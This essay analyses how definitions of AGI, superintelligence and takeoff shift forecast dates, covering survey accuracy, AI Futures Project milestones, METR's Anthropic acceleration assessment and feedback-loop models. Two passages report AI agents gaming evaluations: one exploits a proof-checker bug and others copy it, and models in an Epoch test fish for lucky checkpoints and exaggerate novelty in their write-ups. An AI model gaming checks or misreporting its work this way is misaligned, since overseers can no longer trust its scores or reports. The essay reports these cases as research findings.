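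Forecast dates depend as much on who is asked as on the wording. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, most of whom heard of the survey through X or an AI newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 for the same definition. A year of rapid progress may explain some of the difference, but people who volunteer for a survey about fast AI progress are probably more likely to expect it. Sarma and colleagues also find that much of the disagreement about AGI remains when everyone uses the same definition, even among people who work together and look at the same data.

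### How have recent forecasts fared?

It is too early to score most AGI dates, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Epoch AI compared the 421 forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
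| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. Part of the error arose because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. But revenue grew almost fivefold, so anyone who expected it to double or triple would have been far too low even with the right starting figure.

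Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. The much-criticised scenario *AI 2027* also did well, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

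Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He thinks his mistakes included assuming that progress would fall partway back to its slower pace from before 2024 and reading low scores too literally. When AI improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a rise of two points may precede a very large one.

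The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the late-2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

Forecasts about the real world had mixed results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. But most also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

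Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI companies could improve in their own data centres or sell directly to customers. They were more accurate, or even expected too much, when the outcome depended on the rest of society. This split doesn't exactly match the one between benchmarks and real-world outcomes. The pattern was slightly different in an older Metaculus tournament. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, its forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Revenue since 2024 is a clear exception to the second finding.

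Forecasting benchmarks well also doesn't show that someone's AGI date is right. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Some people with late dates expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but doubt that it will make AI able to do most jobs. The record so far is a good reason to choose earlier dates for definitions based on test scores, and a weaker reason for definitions based on work. It is almost no evidence for earlier dates when the definition requires robots, because almost none of these questions involved robots.

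### One forecaster, many dates

A hypothetical forecaster with fixed beliefs shows what the definition does on its own. Suppose that in December 2026 this person believes the following:

- **Test scores:** An AI will get full marks on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities in July 2028.
- **Remote work:** At the start of 2027, AI can do 30% of remote work better and more cheaply than the people paid to do it, with little supervision. The share grows by 15 percentage points a year.
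- **Robots:** At the start of 2027, machines can do 5% of physical work better and more cheaply than people. That share grows by 5 points a year. A robot will assemble the Metaculus model car in January 2030, after AI has met the other three criteria.
- **Adoption:** Employers take four years to adopt AI for remote work once it is good enough. They take ten years for physical work, because somebody has to build the robots.

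Most of the dates follow directly. For example, AI passes half of remote work after 20 points of growth, which takes 16 months. OpenAI's charter takes one more step if physical jobs count. Using Dingel and Neiman's estimate that people can do 37% of US jobs from home, and counting every job equally, AI can do half of all work when

$$0.37\,(0.30 + 0.15t) + 0.63\,(0.05 + 0.05t) = 0.5$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after the start of 2027. The answer is about 4.1 years, or February 2031.

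| Definition | What has to happen | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter, if physical jobs don't count | AI can do half of remote work | May 2028 |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten abilities | July 2028 |
| General AI, Metaculus | A robot builds the model car | January 2030 |
| AGI, METR, if ability is enough | AI can do 90% of remote work | January 2031 |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter, if physical jobs count | AI can do half of all work | February 2031 |
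| Any remote job | AI can do all remote work | September 2031 |
| AGI, METR, if the AI must be in use | Four years of adoption | January 2035 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do all physical work too | January 2046 |
| Full automation of labour | The same | January 2046 |
| Machines actually do all the work | Ten years of adoption | January 2056 |

With the same beliefs, the forecaster could give a date of 2028 or 2056, depending on the definition. Even definitions that use the word "AGI" give dates almost seven years apart. Measuring work by pay instead of by jobs would move the charter's date from February 2031 to mid-2030, because remote jobs pay more. Unlike the researchers in the 2023 survey, this forecaster gives the same date whether the definition requires every task or every occupation.

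The straight lines keep the arithmetic simple, but the last few per cent of physical work will probably take longer than the rest, which would make the latest dates even later.

The definition also determines which news should change a forecast. If the forecaster learns that the share of physical work machines can do will grow only half as fast, by 2.5 percentage points a year, the dates for remote work don't change. The charter's date, with physical jobs included, moves about 11 months later, to January 2032. The date for high-level machine intelligence moves 19 years later, to 2065.

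## How does the choice of definition change the speed of takeoff?

Takeoff speed is the time between a starting milestone and a finishing one, so it depends on two definitions. Changing either definition changes the answer, even if nobody's expectations about AI change. In an extreme example, the median Metaculus date for superintelligence is earlier than the one for general AI that has to assemble a model car, so measuring takeoff from the model car milestone to superintelligence gives a negative length.

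### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones separately. In order, they are:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
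- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI is far beyond those experts.

In its forecast plots, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, which is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI. None of the four milestones requires a robot.

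The first two are easier to reach than they sound, because they compare AI alone with people alone. Suppose a company's engineers could finish 100 projects a year without AI, AI could finish 110 without engineers, and together they could finish 250. The company would have an Automated Coder, but it would lose more than half its output if it fired the engineers.

### A year of changing forecasts

The table shows how three of the group's forecasters changed their dates during 2026. All dates except those in the last row are medians.

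| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Brendan Halstead | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around January | AC | Late 2029 | None given | Early 2032 |
| 2 April | AC | Mid-2028 | None given | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August | AC | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 10 November | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The April dates moved mostly because AI was getting better at long coding tasks faster than the group had expected. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut it from three years of a person's work to one. He thought the length of task that AI could handle was doubling every four months. At that pace, AI would take about six months to get from one-year to three-year tasks, so the lower requirement could explain roughly a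 third of his shift.

The August dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) have very wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. This is a bigger change than the table suggests, because SAR is a harder milestone than AC. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

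These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out TED-AI in 2027, they would imply an overall chance of about 25–46% for TED-AI that year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

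According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

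That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

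METR tentatively guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI assistance played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. Better training methods like these can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

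Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other AI developers. METR's judgement is still more credible than a company's own claim, because its staff saw the evidence and Anthropic didn't pay them. But the judgement is a guess about causes, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts substantially because of it.

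The measurements are also getting less reliable as AI improves. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Why doubling progress takes so much more than double the work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

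AI models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. Suppose that compute used to supply 40% of progress and algorithms 60%. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve $k$ times as fast to double the total:

$$0.4 + 0.6k = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad k \approx 2.7$$

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. With the same computing power, multiplying labour by $L$ speeds up algorithmic progress only by its square root:

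$$k = \sqrt{L}, \quad \text{so} \quad L = k^2 \approx 7$$

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the same pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much better than having ten people on the team. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

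The same arithmetic shows why the AI Futures Project's model gave such a low chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The chance was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, which was the most aggressive. In August, his median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, and that the gain over unassisted coding doubled every five months. At that rate, coding would have been about 2.5 times as fast by November as without AI. Even if AI had sped up all research work that much, Cotra's formulas would give an overall speed-up of only about 1.35-fold.

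Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold coding speed-up in April, but Kokotajlo discounted this because employees probably overestimate their gains. The model may have failed partly because their estimate was closer to the truth than he thought. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the error but haven't reached strong conclusions. The measurement could also be wrong. If a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, that is some reason to doubt the result as well as the model, especially when most of the evidence is secret.

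Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the new trends. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. Extending the trend in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic, so one mistake could affect several of them, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

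### The feedback loop

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth that could result. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the thing that is growing. A simple version is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = cx^2$$

where $x$ is AI ability, measured in some suitable way, and $c$ is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes six and the one after that three, and the curve reaches infinity after 24 months. Nothing real does that, so at some point obstacles would have to slow growth down.

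The shape of the curve determines whether AGI or superintelligence needs the more careful definition. Suppose the two are four doublings apart, and the first doubling takes a year. The table shows what happens if one forecaster raises the bar for superintelligence by four doublings and another raises the bar for AGI by one.

| Each doubling takes | Original definitions | Higher bar for superintelligence | Higher bar for AGI |
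| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half as long as the last | 22.5 months | 23.9 months | 10.5 months |
| The same time | 4 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Half as long again as the last | 8 years | 49 years | 7 years |

If progress keeps accelerating, a small change to the definition of AGI can halve the length of the takeoff, while even an enormous change to the definition of superintelligence hardly affects it. If progress slows down, the definition of superintelligence matters far more. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion therefore need to define superintelligence more precisely than people who expect one.

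### What could weaken the loop?

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all operate at once:

- **Scaling:** Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data.
- **New paradigms:** Researchers replace today's methods with very different ones.
- **Groups:** Many AGIs work together as an organisation or a market.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI helps to build better AI.

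Recursive improvement can also take several forms. AI can improve the code and chips that the next AI uses, or produce proofs, software and notes that later systems learn from. AI systems can also specialise, which frees up resources for further improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming, no matter what books he owned.

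They list seven possible obstacles and something that might overcome each one.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Developers run out of good new text | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Today's methods | Large neural networks may not be enough | New designs |
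| Harder research | The easiest discoveries come first | Many more AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI may only recombine human concepts | Groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | Tests that AI creates and runs |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

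Genewein and colleagues think the increasing difficulty of research might be only a minor obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At tenfold annual growth in effective computing power, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, at the same cost. But the new researchers would still have to wait for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold if computing power for experiments stays the same.

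Evaluation looks like a more serious problem because a feedback loop improves whatever the developers measure. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents were proving mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents tried to report the cheating and organised a boycott. If something similar happened in AI research, scores could rise sharply while ability barely changed.

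How much the abstraction obstacle matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. An AI trained only on what people knew before Newton probably wouldn't discover general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If today's AI has a similar limit, each system might stall near human level while large groups of systems became far more capable. A forecaster who counts such a group as a superintelligence might then expect a takeoff lasting a few years, while one who requires a single brilliant mind might expect no takeoff.

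A company that discovers a better algorithm usually has to train a new model before it benefits, which also slows takeoff. The AI Futures Project added this step to its model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for steps that the model might be missing. However, the model leaves out the effect of AI speeding up chip design and production. Including it would make long takeoffs less likely.

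### Can AI invent a training method?

An October 2026 test suggests that AI is still a long way from replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

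GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, it achieved 15%, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were.

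GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't match the SDPO paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. They apparently had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out.

Epoch AI's test covered only one research problem, and Anthropic's staff had access to newer internal models. The result is compatible with METR's. If AI did 90% of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would be ten times as fast, but an AI working alone might never finish a project because it couldn't do the other 10%. The test is therefore weak evidence against a large speed-up today and much stronger evidence that SAR had not arrived. It also gives reason to doubt smooth extrapolations to SAR, because the last few tasks may be the hardest.

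High index scores don't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### When does the economy take off?

A forecaster can expect a rapid takeoff in AI ability without expecting rapid economic change. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards.

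Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mainly dispute the last of these. They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than AI's capabilities do. A hospital that gets a superhuman diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade patients to trust it.

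They present this as part of their worldview, not a research finding, but it fits the record so far. AI companies' progress has surprised most forecasters, while the effect on GDP has been as small as most of them expected. The argument is weaker for the feedback loop, because one AI company can change how its researchers work without waiting for hospitals or governments.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of takeoff that depends on economic growth and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

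Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, compared with about 3% now. By this test, takeoff would be slow if the economy grew by 20% a year for four years and then doubled in a single year, and fast if it grew by 3% a year until the year it doubled. Even the slow takeoff would be extraordinary by historical standards, but people would have several years of obvious warning.

The test's advantage is that statisticians already measure output, so nobody has to judge whether a system is smarter than all human experts. But like other economic tests, it can miss a superintelligence that is never used outside the laboratory, and it measures infrastructure at least as much as intelligence.

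### One history, four takeoffs

A hypothetical history shows how much the choice matters.

| Date | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| June 2027 | Automated Coder |
| June 2028 | TED-AI |
| December 2028 | ASI |
| December 2036 | World output completes its first four-year doubling |
| June 2040 | AI becomes self-sufficient |
| December 2042 | World output completes its first one-year doubling |

Four people who agree on every date could still report very different takeoffs.

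| Start | End | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TED-AI | ASI | 6 months |
| Automated Coder | ASI | 18 months |
| TED-AI | First four-year doubling of output | 8 years 6 months |
| TED-AI | Self-sufficient AI | 12 years |

Measuring takeoff from Automated Coder instead of TED-AI triples the time to ASI. If AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the starting point is even earlier and the time to ASI is 27 months. Changing the endpoint from ASI to self-sufficient AI lengthens takeoff much more, because it adds the time needed to build mines, chip factories and robots.

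This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since the four-year doubling ends five years before the one-year doubling begins. A researcher watching AI go from expert level to superintelligence in six months would probably call the same takeoff extremely fast, and both descriptions would be right.

The endpoints also determine which policies appear to slow takeoff. If permits delayed every new factory and power station by three years, takeoff to self-sufficient AI might take 15 years instead of 12, while takeoff from TED-AI to ASI would still take six months. Limiting the computing power companies use for AI research could slow the takeoff to ASI considerably.

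### Did Kokotajlo predict AGI in 2034?

News reports can also misstate a forecast by attaching its date to the wrong milestone. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. But the article also says that he expected autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, so the headline gives his date for superintelligence as his date for AGI.

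If AGI means TED-AI, as it does in his group's charts, his AGI date must have been earlier, because an AI has to reach TED-AI before superintelligence. The coding date also differs slightly from the group's records, which put his median for an Automated Coder in late 2029 at the time.

The article was also out of date. By October, Kokotajlo had published two updates that moved his forecasts earlier, and his median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. He had spent most of the year becoming less sceptical about rapid progress, but a reader who saw only the headline would have thought the opposite.
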